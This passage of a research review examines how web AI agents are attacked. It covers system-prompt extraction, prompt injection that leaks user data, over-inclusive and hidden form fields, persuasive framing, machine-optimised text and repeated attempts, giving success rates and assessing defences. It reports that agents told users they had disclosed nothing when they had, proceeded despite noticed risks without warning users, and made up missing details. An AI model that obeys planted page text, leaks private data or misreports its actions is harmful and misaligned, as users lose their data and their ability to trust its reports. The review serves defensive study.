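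Functionality is a more direct test of whether a recovered prompt works. The researchers ran each agent and a copy using the recovered prompt on 100 tasks from the multimodal version of Mind2Web, the collection behind the EIA experiment, and compared their internal text and actions. Copies using prompts from the older methods wrote fairly similar text, but most failed completely to reproduce the original's actions. Only the prompts recovered by ExtraHerO reproduced a substantial share of the actions. Li and colleagues report that ExtraHerO's average advantage in functionality was 34.3% on agents and 2.3% on chatbots.

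They attribute the similar text to the model's existing ability to do the task. GPT-4o can produce roughly the right steps for booking a flight whatever its system prompt says, so its reasoning will resemble the original agent's. But a harness accepts only certain actions in a certain format, which the model can't infer from general knowledge. Details such as action names are therefore likely to matter more to a copy than the surrounding prose.

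An attacker wouldn't have needed any of this to obtain Browser Use's prompt. According to *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025), the prompt is in a file in the project's public code, and in 2025 it contained no instructions to resist prompt injection. Public prompts are convenient for research because researchers can check their results against the real text. However, an operator who treats a prompt as confidential may also tell the model to protect it, so the scores for Browser Use may be higher than they would be for a confidential prompt.

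### Using a recovered prompt in another attack

Li and colleagues tested how useful recovered system prompts are for further attacks on chatbots by injecting instructions to print a harmless set phrase. The injection succeeded 13.33% of the time without a recovered prompt and 76.67% of the time with one recovered by ExtraHerO. The difference, 63.34 percentage points, is their measure of usefulness.

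Much of this gain may have nothing to do with the prompt's content. One older method, output2prompt, recovered 0.34% of the keywords on average, yet adding the text it recovered raised the success rate to 40.67%. The researchers also worded the injection differently when they included recovered text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that text. A fairer baseline would have kept the wording the same and added an unrelated passage of similar length.

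In the agent experiments, the attacker played a website owner who wanted to stop visiting agents from finishing their tasks. The researchers used the recovered prompt to find an action that would end the task, then tried to make the agent take it. Overall, they report an average advantage in success of 30.5% over older methods.

Browser Use was an exception. Li and colleagues report that performance dropped on this agent, although ExtraHerO had achieved its second-highest similarity score there. They add that an attacker could use another leaked action to send Browser Use to a dead-end page, but they give no success rate. The exception suggests that sentence similarity is a poor guide to the danger of a leak, which may depend on whether the recovered text includes the one action the attacker needs.

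The experiment supports OWASP's view that exposed context mainly helps attackers do other things. It offers less support for the idea that secrecy would have stopped them, since the injection sometimes worked on the chatbots even without recovered text.

### Telling the model not to disclose its prompt

The simplest defence is to tell the model, in the system prompt, not to reveal that prompt. Li and colleagues tested this defence only on chatbots.

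| Attack | Keyword recall, no instruction | Keyword recall, with instruction | Similarity, no instruction | Similarity, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExtraHerO | 49.90 | 14.60 | 81.41 | 72.64 |
| Plain request | 13.44 | 2.67 | 54.08 | 49.42 |
| PRSA | 5.36 | 7.42 | 58.38 | 61.00 |
| output2prompt | 1.11 | 1.79 | 42.40 | 43.18 |

With the instruction in place, ExtraHerO's keyword recall fell by 71% and its similarity by 11%. Li and colleagues conclude that the core of the prompt had not leaked, and the keyword figures support this. The attacker still obtained a description with roughly the right meaning, but without most of the specific terms.

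The instruction didn't weaken PRSA or output2prompt, two older methods that reconstruct a prompt from the chatbot's answers to questions about itself. Both recovered slightly more with the instruction in place, but they recovered little without it, so the increases may be chance. Still, a rule against disclosure leaves a gap, because a chatbot can tell customers what it can do for them without breaking the rule.

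ExtraHerO's undefended keyword recall on chatbots varied within the same paper. It was 30.89 in the main comparison, 21.47 in a test of its components and 49.90 in the test of the instruction. Li and colleagues give no reason, but most likely each test used a different selection of system prompts, since the scores for a plain request also varied (16.53, 0.96 and 13.44, respectively). ExtraHerO's keyword recall had a standard deviation of nearly 30 points in the main comparison, so a sample with more short and simple prompts could raise the average considerably. The fall from 49.90 to 14.60 is a fair estimate of the instruction's effect within that test, but 14.60 can't be meaningfully compared with the main comparison's 30.89.

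In a similar experiment, *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller benefit. They gave four models known system prompts and measured how closely an automated attacker could reconstruct them, on a scale from 0 to 1. A plain instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced average similarity from 0.719 to 0.676, or 6.0%, although similarity rose slightly for Claude Opus 4.5, from 0.600 to 0.616. A longer warning that described known types of attack reduced the average to 0.587, 18.4% below the score with no defense. Zheng and colleagues may have missed a larger loss of detail because they measured only similarity. In Li and colleagues' test, similarity barely changed while keyword recall fell sharply.

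Li and colleagues caution that none of the attacks they tested, including ExtraHerO, was designed to get around a defence. An adaptive attacker would probably recover more. Researchers have also built defences specifically for system prompts, such as the one in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026).

The closest evidence for web agents comes from *Context manipulation attacks*, in which ordinary text on a public website caused Browser Use and Agent-E to leak their prompts. The researchers then added safety guidelines to the system prompt, including a warning about the misuse of tools. With these guidelines, both agents recognised and rejected most simple injections, and sometimes ended the task. The guidelines covered harmful instructions in general, so the result doesn't show how well a rule only about the system prompt would work.

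### Attackers who question the model directly

The highest published rates of prompt leakage come from experiments in which the attacker talks to the model as its user. This attacker can read the whole reply, try again immediately, and doesn't have to divert the model from another person's task. These rates describe how readily models disclose their instructions to a user, and they can't be used as estimates of how often web pages extract them.

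*A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) studied custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions and publish in OpenAI's store. A script sent each one a prepared request and recorded whether it leaked its instructions. The paper's main result is that 92.20% of 14,904 custom GPTs leaked them, though the text also gives the figure as 92.90%.

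The number of GPTs tested for leaks appears to be smaller than 14,904. The researchers' counts for the store's nine categories imply that they tested 4,648 GPTs, of which 4,318 leaked, or 92.90%. The total is smaller because they tested only 200 GPTs from each of two large categories, "Other" and "None". The leak rate ranged only from 88.54% for image generators to 95.31% for programming tools, so the smaller sample doesn't change the conclusion. A yes-or-no score also doesn't measure how much of the instructions leaked, or how accurately.

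Zheng and colleagues questioned 41 commercial models and report extracting system prompts from all of them. However, they counted an extraction as successful when repeated attempts produced similar text, and they had no original prompts to compare it with. They classified 2% of the results as verbatim, 29% as detailed descriptions with specific rules, and 68% as giving only a basic identity and generic guidelines. Eleven of the models named the wrong developer. Some of these descriptions may come more from training than from any hidden prompt, since a model could give the same generic account of itself every time.

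The method did better where Zheng and colleagues could check its results. Their reconstruction of the Grok 4.1 Fast prompt had a similarity of 0.89 with the version xAI had published. They also found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, disclosed its system prompt when they simply asked for it.

In a study called Nevan, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues placed a random 16-character code in a system prompt and instructed the model to protect it. They counted a success only if the exact code appeared in a reply, which removed the uncertainty about whether the extracted text was accurate. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, tried to obtain the code from 363 models on OpenRouter, a service that provides access to models from many companies. It succeeded with 296 of them, or 82%. Another 17 were unsuitable or unreachable, and the remaining 50 answered without revealing the code.

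The attacker also obtained the code from four models released after the researchers had fixed their list. In at least 293 of the 300 successful conversations, it sent only one or two messages, although it may have failed with the same model in earlier conversations. More than half of the successes (170) involved a language other than English. French accounted for a large share of these, but the attacker tried French first, so this isn't evidence that it works better than other languages.

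The remaining models were much harder to break. The attacker opened about 2,700 conversations in the last main phase of the study and obtained the code from one more model. Several leading models from late 2026 did not reveal it, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Newer models weren't always more resistant, since GPT-5 did not reveal the code but the later GPT-5.4 did.

Exact matching makes the Nevan result easy to verify, but it misses paraphrases. A model that refused to repeat the code might still have described every rule in its system prompt, and Nevan would have recorded no leak. The code was also meaningless, and Zoppi Serpa and colleagues point out that a model might protect a real password or a patient's records more carefully.

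GPT-4o, the model behind all six of Li and colleagues' agents, was among the models that revealed the code. An agent built on a model that did not reveal it might disclose less to a web page like the one Li and colleagues used. Nevan did not test this, because Zoppi Serpa and colleagues excluded indirect prompt injection from the study.

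## Experiments on the leakage of user data and secrets

An agent's context contains the user's personal details as well as its system prompt, and a web page may be able to obtain the personal details more easily than the prompt. Researchers first tested this with injected instructions. In several studies from 2026, agents also gave private data to pages that simply asked for it, without any injected instructions.

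### Personal data from a banking agent

In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) tested a fictional bank's assistant in AgentDojo, a simulated environment for agents that use software tools. The assistant had 11 tools and 16 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file or adding up a month's spending. It didn't browse the web, but the injected instructions arrived in the data its tools returned, so they entered the context alongside private information, much as page text does in a web agent.

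The instruction told the assistant to email some of the user's details to an outside address before finishing the task. Alizadeh and colleagues wrote four versions, which asked for:

- the account balance and address;
- the balance and password;
- the balance, password and address;
- the password alone.

The experiments tested each version on all 16 tasks with six models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 4. Most models had an average attack success rate of around 20%, while Llama 4's was 40%.

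Success depended heavily on the type of data. The request for the balance and address worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 93% of tasks and on Llama 4 in 55%. The request for the password alone worked only on Llama 4.

Attacks that asked for the password along with other details succeeded more often, but they counted as successful if any of the requested details leaked. Models often gave the balance and withheld the password, so Alizadeh and colleagues counted password leaks separately. When the instruction asked for the password and one other detail, GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the password in 18.75% of tasks and Llama 4 in 12.5%, while the other four models never did. When it asked for the password and two other details, every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo leaked the password at least once.

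These percentages represent three and two of the 16 tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo also leaked the password when the request included one other detail, but not when it included two. The results suggest that including less sensitive details in a request can weaken a model's refusal, but they don't show that each extra detail makes a leak more likely. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the refusals to safety training, as they noticed in early tests that the word "password" made models more cautious. They report a similar pattern for other sensitive data, such as passport and card numbers.

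Some of the successful attacks may have sent nothing to the attacker. The scoring code for the study's extended tests counts a value as leaked if it appears anywhere in the agent's output, and some of the printed responses read like answers to the user. The user would then have seen an account balance they hadn't asked for. Users might also have noticed unfinished work, since the share of tasks completed correctly fell by 15 to 50 percentage points for most models under attack.

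How often agents leaked data also depended on the user's task. In a larger set of 48 tasks, GPT-4o leaked data most often when the user wanted account information or a change to security settings, and less often when the user wanted to make a payment. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that an instruction to hand over data works better when it resembles the user's task.

### Websites that only ask

*Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites* tested websites that an attacker would own outright. The sites had no injected instructions, hidden text or dark patterns (interface designs that trick people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make). The researchers' software combined hundreds of page types and visual styles with thirty ways of obtaining data, and could produce thousands of sites within hours.

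*Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites* covers twelve recent models and three harnesses. Leading agents gave sensitive data to the paper's test websites, even when their prompts explicitly prohibited sharing it. The sites looked ordinary and asked for the information without hiding anything from human viewers.

Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, measured how often agents submitted sensitive user data to 91 fraudulent sites. They gave each agent a profile that included a US social security number, a payment card and a password. When the agents had no privacy guidance, the most sensitive data reached the attacker in 54.5% of sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5, 61.0% with GPT-5 mini, 82.3% with Llama 4 Scout and 93.1% with Gemini 3 Flash.

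Some of these sites contained injected instructions, so the rates don't isolate the effect of an ordinary request. Roy and colleagues found no clear difference between visible instructions, instructions hidden in page attributes and instructions disguised as system messages. They also report no leaks on ten harmless sites that asked for the same information. However, they counted a leak only when data reached an attacker's server, which may partly explain why they found none on those sites.

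Newer models were much more careful with credentials in *ScamWorld*, a study by a different team from that of *Harness Matters*. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and ran agents on them with six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Depending on the model, the agents completed the fraudulent transaction on 11% to 35% of the sites. They went ahead with 28% of the scams that sought a payment, but only 2% of those that sought credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. When the user's request contained a password, a security code or a wallet's recovery phrase, the agents never submitted it.

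The two studies used different sites and tasks, so the gap between their results doesn't measure progress in the models. Every scam site in ScamWorld displayed a warning sign before the final step, which a real scam site might not do.

In 220 of the 492 ScamWorld runs in which a scam succeeded, the agent noted a specific risk and proceeded anyway. The concern usually appeared in the model's reasoning but not in its messages, so users would often have received no warning. Agents that explained why they had proceeded mostly cited the user's request, and some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees.

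### Forms that ask for more than the user supplied

A website can also obtain data that the user deliberately held back. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to return a purchase and tells the agent only the item, the date and the reason. The shop's form also has a field for other information, such as an order number. The agent could leave the field blank or ask the user, but it could also search the user's account, where it would see past orders and payment details. Later parts of the form have optional fields, with notes suggesting that more background would help, and the agent may fill them with what it has just read.

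Cheong and colleagues call the missing item an information gap. If L is the set of sources that the user provided for the task, and H is the set of more sensitive sources that the agent can reach but the user didn't authorise, the gap is a requested field g for which

g ∉ L and g ∈ H

The answer isn't in the material the user supplied, but the agent can find it elsewhere. The website's owner controls only the form, its explanatory notes and its error messages. The form contains no hidden elements or instructions to leave the user's task.

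The researchers built local websites for four tasks: applying for a job, returning a purchase, booking travel and completing a medical form. They used three harnesses (Browser Use, Agent-E and DoBrowser, a commercial browser extension) with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and ran each combination ten times.

Their measure of over-disclosure is a score, not a share of runs. They sorted the private information in each task into categories and weighted each category by its sensitivity. The score for a run is

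OD = (B + V) / 2

where B is the share of categories disclosed and V is the share of the total weight that those categories carry. For example, suppose a task has four categories with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4. An agent that discloses only the last category has a B of 25% and a V of 40%, so its score is 32.5%. The researchers averaged the scores over runs in which the agent completed the task.

The first test had no information gap, because agents could use all of the user's materials. It compared a plain form with a version that split the form into steps and added notes encouraging extra detail. These are the over-disclosure scores for two of the models in Browser Use:

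| Task | Sonnet 4.6, plain form | Sonnet 4.6, with notes | GPT-5.4, plain form | GPT-5.4, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job application | 16.2% | 64.2% | 9.7% | 35.4% |
| Return of a purchase | 2.6% | 91.9% | 0.0% | 85.8% |
| Travel booking | 6.1% | 59.5% | 0.0% | 46.8% |
| Medical form | 77.1% | 81.3% | 76.9% | 79.0% |

Both models disclosed a great deal on the plain medical form, and the notes added little. In four of its ten job applications with the notes, Sonnet 4.6 noticed how sensitive the materials were and refused to continue. Three weaker models scored zero on the returns form with the notes, but they completed that task in only 10% to 60% of runs.

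Cheong and colleagues then gave agents a short summary that either contained everything the form required or lacked one item. When an item was missing, Claude Haiku 4.5's over-disclosure rose from 0% to 58.1% on the returns form and from 44.5% to 81.3% on the medical form. They conclude that missing information is the main cause of the leaks.

The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. On the travel form, several models disclosed more when the summary was complete, apparently because the notes had more influence when the agent had no missing item to deal with. The notes alone had also produced very high scores on the returns form. In the job application, three models made up the missing email address in every run instead of leaving it blank or searching for it. *Fara-1.5* (2026) records a better response. When the user's request didn't answer a required question, the agent asked the user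 and entered the reply word for word.

Across the three harnesses, the average score was 36.2% for over-disclosure and 38.6% for information about other people, such as relatives and travelling companions. Cheong and colleagues summarise these figures as about 37% unauthorised disclosure, which doesn't mean that 37% of attacks succeeded. They also count every optional field as unauthorised, although many people would willingly name a family contact on a medical form.

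All the fields and notes were visible, so a user who watched closely could have caught the leak, but the experiment assumed that the user didn't intervene. Cheong and colleagues argue that asking the user for approval just before submission would help only a little, since the user would see a form that looked complete and the agent would already have read the private records.

### Hidden fields in a browser extension

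The user is less likely to notice the extra fields if they are invisible. Santos and colleagues made 100 web pages that each showed only an email field and a submit button. The pages also had fields for more of the user's data, hidden through styling or accessibility techniques. The researchers supplied invented personal data, told Anthropic's Claude for Chrome extension to fill in each page, and let it act without asking permission. They ran every page by hand with three models. The table shows how often the attacker received all the data sought. Each figure is based on 20 pages.

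| Data sought by the hidden fields | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's location | 40% | 45% | 80% |
| Details of the user's work | 30% | 45% | 95% |
| Details that identify the user | 25% | 45% | 95% |
| Infrastructure secrets, such as API keys | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Cryptocurrency assets | 0% | 0% | 10% |

An API key is a code that gives software access to a service. Sonnet and Opus never revealed all the secrets in the last two rows, but they often filled hidden fields with ordinary personal data. Santos and colleagues infer that the models were recognising sensitive types of data rather than noticing that the form was deceptive. This could also explain the banking agents' reluctance to email passwords.

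The two stronger models, Sonnet and Opus, leaked all of the user's data more often when the user pasted it into the chat (45% of tests with Sonnet and 39% with Opus) than when the extension had to read it from an open PDF or a web address (less than 12% with either model). Santos and colleagues suggest that a model treats pasted data as already approved for the form. Haiku leaked at a similar rate however it received the data.

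The user would have seen a page that asked only for an email address. In some tests the extension warned the user, but only after submitting the data. It isn't clear how often users got no warning, because the paper doesn't define its category of "stealthy" results. That category covers 42% of the tests on Sonnet, even though all the data leaked in only 27% and the paper describes partial leaks as rare and almost entirely limited to Opus.

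Agents can also misreport what they disclosed. *AgentTell* (2026) examined leaks through an agent's choices. For example, picking a registration route for a particular congregation reveals the user's religion. In 34.5% of 4,663 sessions with a leak, the agent told the user that it had disclosed no personal or account information.

### Changing the goal or completing it

An injected instruction gives the agent a new goal. The banking assistant was supposed to pay a bill, but the attacker's text made it email an account balance to a stranger. An over-inclusive form, which asks for more information than the task requires, does not change the goal. The agent discloses private records because the form makes them seem useful for returning the purchase.

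Web agents can leak sensitive information even without an attacker. *AgentDAM* (2025) found that agents doing simple tasks on harmless sites sometimes disclosed sensitive information that was irrelevant to the task. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) gave three agents 12 realistic tasks with no attacker, and none was fully correct and safe throughout.

A detector of injected instructions looks for text written to direct the model, such as a claim of authority or a new task. A form field labelled "passport number" contains no such text. The field may be reasonable on an airline's site but is excessive on a newsletter's. A detector can't distinguish these cases from the page alone, because the difference depends on the user's task and what the user has agreed to share.

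Cheong and colleagues expect such detectors to miss their forms for this reason, though they didn't test any. *Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites* tested guardrail classifiers, models that screen content for risks, and found that they had difficulty detecting its sites.

When asked directly, agents in ScamWorld identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them earlier. AgentDAM similarly found that models often appear more protective of privacy when asked whether a disclosure is appropriate than when they act. These results suggest that some leaks happen because agents completing a task don't apply judgements they can make when asked.

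The two kinds of attack can overlap, because a page can use both. In the EIA experiment, an added field gave the agent a place to type, and an instruction steered the agent towards it. The notes in GapLeak are a borderline case, because they encourage the agent to provide more information without telling it to do anything outside the task.

An ARIA label can carry an injected instruction that the user never sees. Labels also matter in over-inclusive forms, where the agent uses them to choose which of the user's details to enter in each field. They are especially important for hidden fields, whose purpose the agent can't learn from the visible page. Santos and colleagues used five naming styles for their hidden fields but don't report results for each style, so the effect of the label's wording remains unmeasured.

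### Whether a form could obtain a system prompt

None of these studies tested whether an over-inclusive form could obtain a system prompt, so any conclusion about this is an inference. Such a form would probably work much less well for a system prompt than for an address, because a shop has an ordinary reason to ask for an address but not for an agent's instructions.

The experiments give this view some support. Cheong and colleagues found that the notes on their forms had the most effect when the extra information was closely related to the task. In the hidden-field study, the two stronger models often disclosed a user's location but never disclosed all of the infrastructure secrets, which have little to do with most forms. An operator's instructions are even less related to what a form normally collects.

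The system prompt is more exposed than the private records in GapLeak because it is already in the context at every step, whereas the agent had to find the records before it could disclose them. The agents in Li and colleagues' experiment did type parts of their prompts into a text field, but only under repeated, explicit questioning.

A web form seems more likely to obtain facts from an agent's system prompt than to obtain the prompt's instructions. The prompt in Alizadeh and colleagues' banking experiment, for example, gave the user's name and employer. A job application could reasonably ask for both, and an agent that filled them in would disclose part of its system prompt while doing what the user wanted. A test that checked only for the operator's wording would miss that leak.

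## Experiments that vary the strength of the attack

Researchers call an attack strong for different reasons. Its text may be persuasive, resemble the user's task, or appear where the agent is sure to read it. The attacker may have used a computer to search for the most effective wording, revised the text after seeing how the agent responded, or had more attempts. An attack can have one of these advantages without the others, so the most informative experiments vary one at a time.

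Most of these experiments count a click or a purchase as a success, so their success rates measure how easily a page can redirect an agent. Redirecting an agent may lead to a leak, but it is not itself a leak. None of the experiments tested attacks meant to obtain a system prompt.

### Position and form

In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) used working copies of six websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn, from the REAL test environment. They planted text with a button or link in places that ordinary users can edit, such as a profile or the address of a calendar event. An attack counted as a success if the agent clicked the button or link and landed on another site. The researchers chose this measure because an attacker who controls that site can ask for passwords or plant further instructions there.

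The agents attempted 18 everyday tasks, each with 35 different planted texts, for 630 trials per model.

| Model | Tasks completed with no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |

The average attack success rate was 25%. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 resisted most attacks while completing most tasks. Llama 4 Maverick also had a low attack success rate, but it completed so few tasks that it may often have failed before it could click anything.

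Korgul and colleagues report that small changes to the interface or the context often doubled the attack's success rate. Using a button instead of a link had an even larger effect. In the main experiment, buttons produced 735 of the 948 successes, but each task had only a button or only a link, so differences between tasks could explain part of the gap. The researchers therefore ran a controlled test on the copy of Gmail, with one user task and 35 pairs of texts. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-OSS-120B each clicked the button in 46% of trials and the link in 6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked the button in 66% and the link in 9%.

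The position of the planted text also affected how often the attack succeeded. On the copy of LinkedIn, the user asked whether a job candidate could work in the European Union, and three open models looked for the answer. Planted text succeeded 52% of the time in the "About" section of the candidate's profile, 29% in a recommendation, 9% in one of the candidate's posts and 4% in someone else's post. When the user told the agent to check the "About" section, the success rate rose to 59% there and fell everywhere else. The agent had reason to look for the answer in that section, so the test varied relevance to the question along with position. Liao and colleagues found that position had a similar effect with invisible fields.

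In TRAP, attack success rates were nearly the same whether the harness delivered the page as an accessibility tree, HTML or screenshots. The planted text was visible on the page, so all three would normally have included it, and the result doesn't apply to text in ARIA labels.

The best position for an attacker would be inside the user's own request. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared attacks placed there with attacks placed in web page text. Their benchmark, StakeBench, runs agents in a simulated online shop where the page attacker controls only reviews, ratings and sellers' product details. They tested Browser Use and NanoBrowser, a browser extension that separates planning from navigation, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attacks on the page succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the agent and model, and attacks in the user's request succeeded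 in 77% to 92%. The two sets of attacks also differed in content, so position may not explain the whole gap.

Plainly visible material can also influence an agent's choices without giving it any orders. In a small StakeBench test, the agent chose between three pack sizes of the same drink. After false promotional cues were added to the picture of the least popular pack, its share of selections rose from 10% to 77%. When the pack also had a low rating, its share was 23%.

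### Persuasive framing

The 35 texts in TRAP combined seven kinds of persuasion with five techniques for manipulating language models. Korgul and colleagues report each kind's share of the successful attacks. Every kind appeared in 540 trials, so these shares convert directly into success rates:

| Appeal | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Social proof (other people have done this) | 32% |
| Consistency (it follows from an earlier commitment) | 31% |
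| Reciprocity (a favour deserves a return) | 25% |
| Scarcity (the chance will soon pass) | 24% |
| Authority (someone in charge requires it) | 24% |
| Liking (the request comes from someone friendly) | 21% |
| Unity (we belong to the same group) | 18% |

The user tasks, positions and mix of buttons and links were the same for all seven appeals. The most and least effective appeals differed by 14 points, much less than the 40 to 57 points between buttons and links in the Gmail test. Each appeal was used in only five texts, so some of the differences may come from the particular wording.

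The ranking also varied between models. Appeals to authority worked best against DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, while reciprocity worked best against Gemini 2.5 Flash. A defence that looked only for false claims of authority would have missed most of the successful attacks.

### Fit with the user's task

An injected instruction can work better if it seems to belong to the task. For two of their tasks, Korgul and colleagues changed at most a fifth of each text so that it mentioned what the user had asked for. The attack's average success rate across the six models rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on a calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a food delivery task.

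The effect was uneven. On the calendar task, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 8.6% to 42.9%, while GPT-5's rose from one successful attack in 35 trials to two. On the delivery task, GPT-5 resisted every attack in both versions. The researchers describe these as the two most vulnerable tasks, but the rates before the change were far below the benchmark's 25% average. The low starting rate also makes the calendar task's increase look dramatic as a multiple (5.6 times).

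Wang and colleagues more directly varied how much the attacker's goal differed from the user's. The user always wanted to buy something. The attacker wanted the agent to buy a different product of the same kind, buy another kind of product, or do something other than buying.

| Attacker's goal | Browser Use, attack succeeded | Browser Use, user's task disrupted | NanoBrowser, attack succeeded | NanoBrowser, user's task disrupted |
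|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a product of the same kind | 71% | 13% | 79% | 8% |
| Buy a product of another kind | 31% | 10% | 28% | 13% |
| Do something else | 6% | 28% | 28% | 49% |

The attacker goals closest to the user's task succeeded most often. They also disrupted the task relatively little, so a user who checked only that the agent had bought something might not notice the attack. With the most distant goal, the agents often completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's goal. A request for a system prompt might also do poorly because it is far from the user's task, although StakeBench didn't include one.

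Two of StakeBench's twelve attack goals involve disclosure, one of order or payment data and the other of personal information. Attacks aimed at order or payment data had the lowest success rate of the twelve goals and produced the most erratic behaviour, such as repeated loops and unstable navigation.

Material around the instruction can make it more or less believable. In another test, Wang and colleagues used a malicious review to try to make the agent cancel an order, and varied only the review's rating. With GPT-5, the attack succeeded 56% of the time when the rating matched the negative review and 19% when it contradicted it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded 86% of the time in both cases. GPT-5's lower rate for mismatched ratings offers little protection in practice, because whoever writes the review also chooses the rating.

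The researchers also varied how much of the task Browser Use had to complete before it met the instruction. The attack succeeded in 71% of runs that started at the shop's home page and 97% of runs that started at the planted text. The overall success rate is a product:

P(success) = P(agent reaches the text) × P(agent obeys | it has reached the text)

If the starting point affected only the agent's chance of reaching the text, the agent reached it in about 73% of the full runs (0.71 ÷ 0.97). Wang and colleagues conclude that measured rates understate the danger to more capable agents, because those agents will get lost less often. This follows only if more capable agents are just as likely to obey what they read, but GPT-5's results in TRAP suggest that a capable model can also be more resistant.

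### Text optimised by machine

An attacker who has a copy of the model can search automatically for text that makes a chosen action as likely as possible. The text need not be persuasive, or even readable, to a person. Johnson and colleagues did this with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Their agent received each page as an accessibility tree, and they assumed that the attacker could change part of the page's HTML.

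For each of five real websites, one text was optimised against 25 user requests and tested on 200 other requests. The text produced the attacker's chosen action, such as clicking an advertisement or closing the tab, in at least 83% of tests on every site. The attacker therefore didn't need to know the user's request, but did need to know the page and the model.

In a further experiment on disclosure, the researchers optimised a text on copies of eight login pages and then planted it on eleven other login pages. The agent revealed both the username and the password on three of the eleven, and at least one of them on six. It leaked information on seven of the eight pages used for optimisation. The attack's success rate fell sharply on unfamiliar pages, though with only eleven of them the true rate is uncertain.

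The login experiment also assumed that the victim had installed a malicious browser extension, which added the text to each page. An extension with that much access could often read the password as the agent typed it, without manipulating the agent. The experiment is therefore better evidence that optimised text can cause a leak than that an attacker would have reason to use this method.

### Learning from the target's responses

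Attackers usually can't inspect a commercial model but may be able to watch how an agent responds. *AdvAgent* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested the value of this feedback on SeeAct, the harness from the EIA experiment. The attacker could edit the page's HTML but had no access to the model. The researchers used records of which texts had worked on SeeAct to train a second language model to write text for hidden attributes such as ARIA labels.

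An attack succeeded if it changed a detail of the agent's action, for example by making the agent buy shares in the wrong company. No information left the user's side. On 200 tasks outside the training set, the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time with GPT-4V and 99.8% with Gemini 1.5 Flash. These models are now old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but the comparisons between methods are still useful:

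| Source of the injected text, tested on GPT-4V | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Optimised on a different, open model | 0% |
| Adapted from a hand-written attack | 45.4% |
| Written by GPT-4 without feedback | 64.3% |
| Trained only on texts that had worked | 69.5% |
| Trained on both successes and failures | 97.5% |

The last two rows are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the final stage of training. Learning from failures as well as successes added 28 points. Xu and colleagues also found pairs of texts that differed by a single word, only one of which worked. An attacker without feedback would have trouble predicting such differences. ExtraHerO, which extracted system prompts through repeated questioning, benefited from feedback in a similar way.

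AdvAgent also qualifies a result from the EIA experiment, in which invisible text could change where SeeAct typed but not what it typed. In AdvAgent, invisible text did change what SeeAct typed, so choosing the action from a screenshot first protects users less than the EIA experiment suggested. The results may differ because one company's name fits the field as well as another's, whereas the user's full request doesn't.

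### Repeated attempts

An attack that rarely works can still succeed if the attacker keeps trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't affect the others. The chance that a single attempt fails is 1 − p, and the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

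With a 1% chance per attempt, this comes to about 10% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100.

The formula is a fair guide to whether a page's attack will succeed against at least one of a hundred unrelated visitors, but a poor one for a hundred attempts on the same agent, because those attempts aren't independent. Some situations are much easier to attack than others. If an attack always works in one situation out of five and never in the other four, its success rate is 20% whether it is tried once or a hundred times in each. A model that always chooses its most probable output will also tend to respond to the same text in the same way. But an adaptive attacker can learn from each failure, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed than the first.

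Published figures for Anthropic's models show how far off the formula can be. They come from system cards, documents in which a company describes a model's capabilities and safety tests. The technology news site VentureBeat reported figures from the card for Claude Opus 4.6, and *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarises the card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
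|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Nearly 100% |
| Mythos Preview, ART benchmark | 0.6% | 4.8% after 100 | 45% |

Without safeguards outside the model, the attacker's success rate against Opus 4.6 was 78.6% after 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed that figure after eight. The figure equals 11 out of 14, so the test may have involved only a few situations, and every attempt may have failed in some of them. With the safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts fell to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed, even without safeguards.

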